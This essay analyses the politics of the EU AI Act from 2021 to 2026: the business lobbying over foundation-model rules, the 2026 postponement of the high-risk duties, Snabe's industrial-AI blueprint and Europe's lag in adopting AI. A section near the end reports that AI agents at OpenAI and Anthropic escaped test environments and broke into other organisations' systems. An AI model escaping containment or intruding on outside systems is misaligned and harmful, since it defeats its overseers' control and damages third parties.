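The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. At first, companies complained mainly about cost and red tape. The left-behind argument became prominent in 2023, by which time large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write and answer questions) were famous, and France and Germany each had a start-up that hoped to compete in building them.

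### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse because of it. High-risk systems include those used to sort job applicants or judge who should get a loan. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no duties for most other AI, and it does not cover military AI.

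According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the Commission adapted this system from EU product safety law, under which manufacturers confirm that a product meets the rules before they sell it. Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

Large language models did not fit this design because they have no single use. A company that builds a tool for screening job applicants on OpenAI's GPT-4 must show that the tool is accurate and fair, but only OpenAI knows how it trained the model. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and whether their developers should have duties of their own became one of the hardest questions in the negotiations.

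The Act covers anyone who sells AI in the EU, so an American company has the same duties there as a French one. The law could still hurt European companies more. Many of them are small, which makes compliance harder, as it did under the GDPR, and young companies usually depend on their home market.

### How the EU negotiates a law

Only the Commission can propose an EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each adopt their own version. Negotiators from all three settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues, and both Parliament and the Council must approve the result.

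The Council usually needs at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, to pass a law. Four governments can block one if they represent more than 35 percent. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's people, so they needed only one ally to stop the Act. Timing also strengthened their position, because Parliament faced elections in June 2024 and failing to agree before then could have delayed the Act for a long time.

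### Business opinion and the first drafts

In 2020 the Commission asked the public what AI rules it should propose. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the replies, 201 from companies and business associations and the rest from universities, campaign groups, trade unions and public bodies. They averaged each organisation's answers into a score from 1 to 5 for how important it considered mandatory requirements such as record-keeping and human oversight.

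Businesses averaged 4.18, compared with 4.54 for universities and 4.72 for campaign groups. So businesses wanted lighter rules, but they still thought binding rules were important. Technology companies scored about the same as other businesses. One industry association warned that strict liability for AI would have "a chilling effect on innovation", an objection about cost that does not depend on what other countries do.

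Tallberg and colleagues then compared countries by the strength of their commercial AI sector, using an index of factors such as start-ups and investment. Businesses scored about 4.4 in the countries with the weakest sectors and about 4.1 in those with the strongest, and the gap between businesses and everyone else was wider where the sector was stronger. Companies seem to have objected most where they had a realistic chance of competing. If they had opposed rules mainly because their country was already behind, the pattern should have been the reverse.

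The differences are small on a five-point scale, and the organisations may not be typical because they chose to reply. They also replied before ChatGPT existed. But the pattern fits what happened in 2023, when the loudest opposition came from France and Germany, which have two of the strongest AI sectors in the EU.

Governments at first moved towards regulating general-purpose AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing traces the drafts written under each of the Council's rotating presidencies. Slovenia's 2021 draft imposed no duties on general-purpose AI unless someone put it to a regulated use. France's 2022 draft imposed some duties on general-purpose AI that could become part of a high-risk system, and the Czech draft went further. The Council adopted its position unanimously in December 2022, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). A presidency drafts compromises for all 27 governments, so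 the French draft did not simply reflect France's own view. But a year later France was leading the opposition to such duties, and by then it had an AI company that it wanted to protect.

### Parliament's text and the open letter

Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28. It introduced the term "foundation model" and imposed duties on the developers of every such model, whatever its use. Developers would have to reduce risks, document their models for the companies that built on them, and let independent experts test the models before release and regularly afterwards. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) explained these duties to French readers.

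The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called Parliament's position "excessive", according to AI Business' *France*. He wanted Europeans to develop their own chatbots rather than merely attract foreign ones, so he was worried that Europe would lag in producing them.

On 30 June more than 150 executives and other business figures published the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* and the other EU institutions. The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, the chairman of Airbus, the chief AI scientist of Meta and the three founders of Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old. They predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw from European AI, leaving "a critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States. They compared generative AI to the internet and silicon chips and wrote that the states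 with the most powerful language models would have a decisive advantage.

The link to productivity is the weakest step in this argument, because Europe could lag in producing models without lagging in using them. A lack of European models would open a productivity gap only if the rules also kept foreign models out, or if foreign suppliers treated European customers badly. The claim about a decisive advantage for states concerns power rather than productivity, and the signatories offered no evidence for it.

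They accepted that developers should have a duty of care, label AI-generated content and test new models for safety before release, and they wanted these requirements enforced. But they objected to fixing the details in law when people knew little about the real risks. They proposed broad principles, which an expert regulator would adapt as risks appeared, and a binding agreement with the United States. This is closer to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend than to having no regulation.

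*Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023) reports mixed replies to the executives. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that the Act would protect people while society was still learning about the risks. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, partly agreed with the executives. He thought that Europe was behind in the technology and that regulating it first would make catching up harder, especially for start-ups without Google's "armada of lawyers". But he added that the first to regulate can set the pace for others, as the EU did with the GDPR.

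### The breakdown of talks in November 2023

By the trilogue of 24 October, Parliament had stopped insisting that all foundation models be treated equally. Negotiators were close to a tiered approach, with lighter duties for most models and stricter ones for the most powerful, nearly all of which came from outside Europe. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. It would require every developer to provide technical documentation and show that it respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits.

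Then France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Taylor Wessing dates the walkout to 9 November, but the evidence better supports Friday 10 November, because Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, recalled leaving the room that Friday. He told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that he had put the Act's chance of passing at no more than 10 percent at the time (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

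In a joint paper circulated on 18 November, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted by Rinke in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, and argued that the risks lay in applications of AI, not in the technology itself. Developers would publish data sheets describing their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies. Authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. A parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

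### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cédric O

Most observers traced the reversal to two start-ups. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, had backing from the German companies SAP and Bosch and the enthusiastic support of the German government. Cédric O, a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron and his digital minister until 2022, handled Mistral's lobbying. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) describes him as a co-founder of the company. O had also helped to start the open letter, according to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by a campaigner at the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory.

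The start-ups had a reasonable case. American companies were far ahead in computing power, money, data and talent, but European ones were beginning to gain ground, and Aleph Alpha had just announced commitments of $500 million. A compliance burden that Google would hardly notice could slow a small company just as it had a chance to catch up. The GDPR had shown that a European law could strengthen the largest American companies, at least for a while. The Act's history also supported the complaint about rigid law, since the 2021 proposal had overlooked the most important AI products of the following two years.

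Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also argued on principle that governments should regulate what people do with language models rather than the models themselves. He compared them to the programming language C, which governments do not ban even though people can use it to write malware, which is banned (quoted in Willison 2023). The German industry association Bitkom objected to the tiers on similar grounds, saying that a model's size does not measure its risk and that Europe was in danger of driving AI companies and experts abroad.

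Mensch's comparison of language models to programming languages works for many harms, but not for those that come from the model itself. A programming language does only what a programmer tells it to do, whereas a language model acquires its abilities in training, and even its developers do not fully understand how it works. If a model is good at finding security flaws, every product built on it has that ability too. Bitkom was right that size is a crude measure of risk, but a size threshold also spares small developers, which is what the start-ups said they needed.

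### What the critics answered

Bengio and colleagues, 14 AI specialists writing in *Le Monde*, argued for regulation on economic grounds. Without binding duties on model developers, they wrote, Europe's carmakers, hospitals and small software firms would be responsible for faults in models they had not built and could not repair. European industry has far more users of foundation models than makers of them, so a rule that protected Mistral could cost other European companies more than it saved. Jascha Bareis, a researcher in Karlsruhe, made the same point about small businesses and public agencies in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

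The 14 specialists also expected that complying with the Act would make people trust European developers' models more, which would help sell them. This claim is more speculative, because the Commission had hoped that strict rules would reassure the public about GM crops, and farmers still did not grow them.

On 26 November an open letter urged Macron and the leaders of Germany and Italy not to let companies regulate themselves, according to Euronews (2023). Two days later a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed Act "would be regarded as a historic failure" (quoted in Bareis). Bareis argued that the three-country plan had no enforcement at all. This slightly overstates the case, because the plan allowed for eventual sanctions, but his concern was fair. A developer could break the code several times before facing sanctions, and by then thousands of products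 might depend on its model.

Voss, a conservative who often sided with business on digital laws, also rejected the plan. He noted that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which was what Parliament had asked for.

### What the argument changed in the text

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and proposed codes of practice to help developers comply. Negotiators agreed on the main terms for these models early on 7 December and on the whole Act by the night of 8 December. Police use of facial recognition and similar tools held up the talks longer than language models did, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

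| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three-country paper, November 2023 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Binding for all foundation models | Data sheets under a code of conduct | Binding, with an exemption for many open-source models |
| Reducing and testing for risks | Binding for all, with independent experts | Left to the code | Binding only for models with "systemic risk" |
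| Penalties | Fines | Only after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. At the time of the deal, probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had exceeded this threshold. All developers, including open-source ones, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, which Europe's creative industries had lobbied for.

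The three governments lost on their main demand, since the duties are binding and the Commission can fine companies that ignore them. The start-ups still did a good deal better than they would have under Parliament's text. Most developers are exempt from the duty to test for and reduce risks, and the largest need not hire independent testers. The open-source exemption helped Mistral in particular, which had published its early models for anyone to download.

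Parliament had accepted the tiers by 24 October, before the talks broke down, so they did not result from the paper of 18 November. The final text differs from the Spanish draft of 5 November mainly in omitting the audits and the registration of the most powerful models. The public dispute seems to have changed the text less than the quieter lobbying of the summer and early autumn did.

At this stage, the left-behind argument had little effect on the rest of the Act. The version adopted in 2024 still included the bans and the duties for high-risk systems, though the EU later postponed the high-risk rules.

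### Who persuaded the negotiators

Large American companies wanted much the same thing as the start-ups. Google and Microsoft had pressed the EU to regulate the companies that build on models rather than those that make them, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). Corporate Europe Observatory found that 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, and that 66 percent of the meetings involving members of Parliament were with corporate interests. These counts show who had access, but not whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

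In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang Zijian (2025) tried to separate the influence of the two groups. Wang used process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step and checks which explanation fits each step. The sources were drafts, position papers, records of lobbying meetings and news reports from June 2022 to December 2023.

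He found that Parliament kept its strict position until June 2023 despite heavy lobbying by multinational companies, and that the text softened only after local companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha joined the lobbying. He attributes their influence to better access to their own governments, more believable information and an appeal to values that EU lawmakers shared, above all technological independence from the United States. Lawmakers could discount Google's warning that Europe would fall behind as self-interest, but Mistral, which gave the same warning, was the kind of company they hoped to create.

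The explanation is plausible, and the French reversal supports it, but the timing may have another cause. Parliament did not have to bargain with the governments over its text until the second half of 2023, and its opening position would probably have softened in the trilogues anyway. The American companies also lobbied throughout, so their efforts may have combined with those of the start-ups.

### Macron's warning and the final votes

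Macron attacked the deal on 11 December. He said that Europe was very far behind the Americans and the Chinese and risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". He added that the British would not face the same restrictions and that the EU would have to reopen the rules if it lost leading companies because of them, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, replied that the Act would strengthen innovation by giving companies legal certainty, ANSA (2024) reported.

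Some business critics came to agree with her on certainty. The chairman and the chief executive of the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) had both signed the open letter. In January 2024, as the German government hesitated over its vote, the association still disliked parts of the text but asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage by leaving companies with months of uncertainty (KI Bundesverband, 2024). Hoechst had the same problem in the 1980s, when Germany had no law that allowed its insulin factory.

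The governments' ambassadors approved the deal unanimously on 2 February 2024. Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

### Carme Artigas's charge

Carme Artigas led the negotiations for the Council as Spain's minister for AI. In late 2024, when she was co-chair of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, she told a start-up forum that it was an "absolute lie" that the Act was killing innovation. She said that the United States had promoted this story to discourage investment in Europe and make European start-ups cheaper to buy, and that the start-ups were "buying that narrative", according to Science|Business' *EU is 'losing the narrative battle' over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024).

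Artigas was defending a deal she had helped negotiate, and her claim about motive is hard to test. American companies did benefit when others repeated the story. But Europeans had warned of falling behind since at least the Bangemann report of 1994, and in 2023 a former French minister, the chairman of Airbus and a German investor started the open letter.

Two other Europeans gave more qualified views to the same outlet. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, agreed that American companies had an interest in the story but saw a "kernel of truth" in it, since the Act might harm parts of the industry. Clark Parsons, the head of a start-up association, had signed the 2023 letter but now said that founders were leaving for San Francisco for capital, customers who adopt products early, talent and better chances of selling their companies, not because of regulation. He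 added that founders still saw even light rules as a burden when the United States had none.

### What became of the two start-ups

The open letter's predictions cannot be checked directly because they were about Parliament's stricter text, which did not become law. Macron's warning was about the final text, and the two companies that France and Germany had tried to protect are a rough test of it.

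Mistral stayed in Paris and grew. Two days after the deal it released Mixtral, which matched or beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on many benchmarks, according to Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). In the same week it announced €385 million in new funding, led by the American firm Andreessen Horowitz. It raised another €600 million in June 2024, at a valuation of about €6 billion. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion and became its largest shareholder, at a valuation of almost €12 billion. Investors had read the Act by then and did not withdraw. Mistral's rising valuation also counts against Artigas's theory that the story was making start-ups cheap, at least for the most attractive one.

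Mistral had asked for lighter rules in the name of European sovereignty, but it was less independent of American companies than its lobbying had implied. In February 2024, two weeks before Parliament's final vote, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which took a €15 million stake and began to offer Mistral's newest model to its cloud customers. The stake was too small to give Microsoft control, but several members of Parliament felt misled.

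In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest language models and turned to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI, including models made by others. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. The rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply, so compliance cannot have weakened the company, although the prospect of the rules might have discouraged some investors. Mistral faced the same prospect and grew, so the law is a poor explanation for the difference between the two companies. The cost of competing with much richer American companies is a better one.

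Neither company has caught up with the American leaders, but the lag in production existed before the Act. Mistral's funding, though large for Europe, has remained far smaller than OpenAI's. The two cases also provide little evidence about start-ups that were never founded, and the evidence on the GDPR and GM crops has the same gap.

In July 2025 Mistral agreed to follow the code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts had drafted under the Act. Meta refused to sign it. That same month Mensch joined the heads of other European companies in asking the EU to delay the rules that had not yet taken effect.

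## The postponement of the EU's high-risk AI rules, 2025–2026

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties were to be phased in. The bans would apply from February 2025, and the duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. High-risk AI built into products that already had EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, had until August 2027. This schedule gave opponents who had failed to stop the high-risk rules two more years to argue against them.

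### Draghi's report and his call for a pause

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, published a report on Europe's competitiveness at the European Commission's request. He found that the gap between EU and American output grew from about 15 percent in 2002 to 30 percent in 2023, and he blamed technology for much of it. Outside the main computing and communications industries, European productivity roughly kept pace with American productivity from 2000 to 2019. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European.

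Draghi's main remedies were more investment, some 750 to 800 billion euros a year, and a single market in which young companies could grow. This emphasis is close to Bradford's diagnosis of Europe's lag in internet services. But he also counted about 100 EU laws on technology and criticised them for trying to prevent harms in advance. His example from the AI Act was the extra duties for general-purpose models above a fixed amount of computing power.

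Draghi went further in a speech in September 2025, calling on the EU to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He accepted that the bans had taken effect without much trouble and that the code of practice had clarified the duties for general-purpose models.

This applies the case for waiting to the rule itself, but compliance costs appear mainly once companies start to comply. The Commission's own research centre conceded that "only implementation can answer empirical questions" such as how the burden falls on firms of different sizes, according to King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a law firm's briefing for AI companies outside the EU. A pause would give officials time to finish their guidance, but it would reveal little about the drawbacks that worried Draghi.

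### Vance in Paris

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, JD Vance told heads of government that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off and would favour established companies over new ones. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

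Vance's motives are easy to question. If strict rules only made Europe fall behind, an American government that wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to object to them. He objected largely because the rules also bind American companies that sell in Europe, and he said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on them. His argument could still be right, and his claim that regulation favors established companies has some support from the GDPR, which at first strengthened Google and Facebook.

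Europeans were already moving in the same direction. At the summit, Macron promised simpler rules and von der Leyen announced a plan to raise 200 billion euros for AI. That week the Commission also withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Governments and businesses had long opposed the proposal, so the withdrawal was not simply a response to Vance.

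### The request to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Their request covered both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and argued that a delay would show investors that Europe was serious about competing.

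Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, thought a pause was not enough and wanted the EU to rewrite the rules, so he did not sign. The signatories differed from the business figures who had written to the EU in 2023. Mistral made language models, but many of the others mainly built AI into their products or used it in their work. The 2023 letter focused on Europe's chances of producing models, while this one also concerned the cost of using them.

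A Commission spokesman replied the next day that "there is no stop the clock". The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, had said in June that she would not rule out postponing parts of it if the technical standards were late.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is a law that amends several other laws at once. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other compliance support were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve months for AI inside regulated products. Even without that confirmation, the duties would start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside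 regulated products.

Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates because they let companies plan, and they adopted the latest proposed dates as the only deadlines. They reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it in June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties for stand-alone systems had originally been due to apply less than five weeks later.

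| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Eight bans, including social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for products already on sale |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
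| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Some of the changes are permanent. The Act already let small firms file simpler paperwork and capped their fines at a lower level. The 2026 law extends similar relief to "small mid-caps", companies with up to about 750 employees. It also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission can instead add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the separate EU law on machines. The Commission can also limit how the Act applies to medical devices, toys, lifts and boats where their own safety laws already contain similar requirements.

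The new ban covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, including apps that remove clothes from photographs. It was not in the Commission's proposal. Lawmakers added it after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, now lists nine banned practices. The left-behind argument seems to have had little force against a harm that already had victims, since the EU quickly added this ban to the same law that postponed its rules on harms that were mostly still predictions.

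### Unfinished standards or fear of falling behind

The official reason for the delay was that the rules were not ready to apply. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them suitably accurate and to use suitable data, but it does not specify how accurate a system for screening job applicants must be or how to measure accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to supply those details. If a company follows an approved standard, its system is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, companies would have to work out the requirements themselves and hope that the regulator agreed, and some makers of systems that identify people by their faces or bodies would also have to pay an outside organization to check them.

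The standards were due in 2025 and were still unfinished in 2026. King & Spalding reports that the Commission also missed its legal deadline of February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The firm calls the Act "legislating by hypothesis" and treats the need for an extension as proof of a structural fault, which goes too far because standards are often late in other fields. But a small company could not reasonably have prepared for August 2026 without knowing whether the rules covered its product.

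The other explanation is that the EU gave in to fear of falling behind. Both reasons were present, but fear would also predict a pause on the general-purpose duties, since the companies had asked for one and those rules govern the part of the industry where Europe lags most. The EU kept those duties because they had a finished code of practice, and postponed the high-risk rules because their standards were not finished.

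The 2026 law also gives governments another year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI products under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes exist largely to help companies innovate, so a government worried only about falling behind would have hurried to set them up. The delay suggests that administrations were simply late.

The late standards were a reason to delay the rules, but not to make permanent changes such as taking machinery out of the Act's direct reach or giving larger companies relief meant for small ones. Postponement was also not the only remedy, because the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half the members of the committee drafting the standards came from companies or consultancies. Some of the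 industry that complained about the missing standards was therefore helping to write them, although the delay is more likely due to slow agreement among many members than to sabotage.

Most plausibly, unfinished standards determined which duties the EU postponed, while worry about competitiveness made postponement politically easy and led the EU to add the permanent relief. If the standards had been ready, the Commission would probably have kept to its July 2025 refusal to postpone. With the standards late but no pressure over competitiveness, it might have used its own specifications or a shorter delay.

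### Cosmetic change or retreat

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the new law's changes are "more cosmetic than real". She says that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She is largely right that little has changed for stand-alone systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will face much the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

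Companies and trade bodies also told Politico that the Commission's wider campaign to cut red tape, which had produced about a dozen omnibus bills since February 2025, was too slow, too costly and too complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). A representative of the chemical company INEOS said the EU was "hardwired" to create rules and bad at removing them. These complaints covered energy, chemicals and farming as well as AI, so they are weak evidence about the AI law.

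In November 2025 more than 120 organisations, including digital-rights groups, said the Commission's digital proposals, which also covered changes to the GDPR, were the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but were worried about postponing the high-risk duties while the technology was changing so fast.

The critics who speak of a retreat have a point, because the postponement does more than delay the high-risk duties. The duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Public authorities must eventually comply even for older systems, but private companies need not. Moving the start date by 16 months therefore exempts another 16 months of products, possibly for as long as they remain in use. For example, a bank that installs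 a credit-scoring system in mid-2027 may never have to meet the duties.

How much this matters depends on how often makers redesign their systems. AI products change quickly, so many will probably fall under the rules within a few years. Products that are rarely updated could remain exempt for a long time, which is the kind of problem Collingridge described with controlling a technology late. The postponement therefore has a real effect, but a much smaller one than repeal would have.

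The delay also created problems for the companies it was supposed to help. From November 2025 until late June 2026, they could not be sure whether the duties would start in August. Firms that prepared early had spent money that slower rivals could put off spending. The possibility that the dates will change again could also discourage investment, as uncertainty over stem-cell funding seems to have discouraged American research.

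### Twelve to eighteen months

The argument was soon made again, this time with a deadline. In June 2026 von der Leyen appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish businessman, as the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, meaning AI used in sectors such as manufacturing, health and farming. Snabe had been joint chief executive of the software company SAP and was chairman of Siemens.

Snabe's appointment drew complaints about a conflict of interest, as Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*. He remained chairman of Siemens, which sells factory equipment and so has a stake in the exemption for machinery. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, noted that Siemens had helped to roll back the AI Act only weeks before the appointment. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe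 as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the post was unpaid, officials had checked for conflicts, and Snabe would suspend his seats at Google Cloud and C3.ai, two American sellers of AI services.

Snabe presented his blueprint on 30 November 2026, four months early, because AI was advancing so fast. He judged that Europe had about 12 to 18 months to act. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) presented this as a deadline for catching up, but the blueprint's claim is narrower. As quoted in B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), it gives Europe 12 to 18 months to create momentum and direction if it wants to be a leader in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. Snabe conceded that Europe was "far behind" in developing AI but thought it could still gain a great deal from using it.

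The figures reported from the blueprint show how far Europe lags in AI, but not how long it has to catch up. The United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and Europe, including Britain, 2, according to 观察者网's *追赶中美只剩12至18个月？* (2026). Europe has less than 5 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and the euro area has grown by only about 1 percent a year for two decades. The deadline is presented as an assessment, and Snabe gave the speed of AI progress as the reason for urgency. Rapid progress makes delay more harmful, but it does not show that the chance to catch up will end in 2028.

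Earlier forecasts had longer deadlines. In 1994 Bangemann's group warned of disaster in less than ten years, and in 2003 Busquin gave Europe ten. In October 2025 the European Commission called AI "a unique window of opportunity" without saying when the window would close. People can soon check a forecast with a short deadline, but "momentum and direction" are so vague that supporters could declare success or failure in 2028 on the same evidence.

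Regulation is only a small part of what Snabe proposes. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists four conditions for progress: simplified rules, data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. Certification is a kind of rule, and Snabe expects it to speed up adoption. Much of the rest is about capacity, including 15 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2030, a European chip design company and European models for research and cybersecurity. If these are the main gaps, repealing the high-risk duties would not close them.

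The blueprint is not binding, and the Commission is taking comments until 22 January 2027, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). Its timing could still affect the AI Act. Twelve months from its publication is the end of November 2027, two days before the postponed duties for stand-alone systems begin. If the standards are late again, opponents will be able to argue that the rules are arriving just when Europe must not slow down.

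### Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic

Meanwhile, the Commission was preparing to use the part of the Act that it had not postponed. On 4 December 2026, four days after Snabe presented his blueprint, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission has had the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

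Von der Leyen's positions in September and November are less contradictory than they seem. In September she called for pacing the most advanced models (Euronews, 2026, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*). In November she wanted European innovation to reach "our hospitals, factories and farms in months" (Vyggo, 2026, *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI*). A government can consistently restrain the few companies that build the most powerful models and still encourage hospitals to use existing ones. Europe has few such developers, so its industry would lose little directly from restraint, though it could suffer if American companies responded by withholding products.

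The two policies conflict more over the high-risk duties, which apply to the uses that the Commission wants to speed up. An agent that breaks into other systems during a test could also do so when a hospital or factory runs it, and the postponed duties on testing and human oversight address some of that danger. Breaking into outside systems is a harm that has already occurred, so investigating it is not precautionary in the way the high-risk rules are. But the Commission's legal case is uncertain. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the tests outside the Act.

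## Whether regulation explains Europe's lag in using AI

The companies that asked the EU to delay the high-risk rules argued that regulation makes AI harder to use as well as harder to build. Europeans do use AI less than Americans do, but the evidence that the rules account for a good part of the difference is much weaker.

### How large the gap is

The most careful comparison is *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The economists asked workers in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden whether they used generative AI, which creates text, images or other content, for their jobs. They collected about 5,000 answers per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. A survey company recruited the workers online, so the samples were not random, but the economists weighted the answers to match each country's workforce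 by characteristics including age, sex, education and income.

In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used AI at work, against an average of 32 percent in six European countries. Among the six, the share was highest in Britain, at 36 percent, and lowest in Italy, at 26 percent. American workers also spent 5.2 percent of their working hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

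| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs, early 2026 | 43% | 32% (six countries) |
| Working time saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.3% | 1.4% (six countries) |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% (EU) |
| Firms using AI for any purpose, early 2025 | 34% (projected) | 20% (EU) |

Bick and colleagues estimated the time saved by asking AI users how many extra hours they would have needed in the previous week without it, and counted non-users as saving nothing. Users reported saving about 0.6 hours for every hour they spent with AI. This is within the 5 to 96 percent range of gains found in controlled experiments but about twice the experimental average, so users may have overestimated their savings. An overestimate would matter little for the comparison between countries, because most of the difference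 comes from how many people use AI, not how much time each user saves.

The 34 percent for American firms is a projection, not a survey result. In early 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms only whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and 7 percent said they did. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked about eight kinds of AI used for any purpose. European countries with more firms using AI in production also have more firms using it for any purpose, and Bick and colleagues applied that relationship to the American 7 percent. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, lowers the projection to 30 percent.

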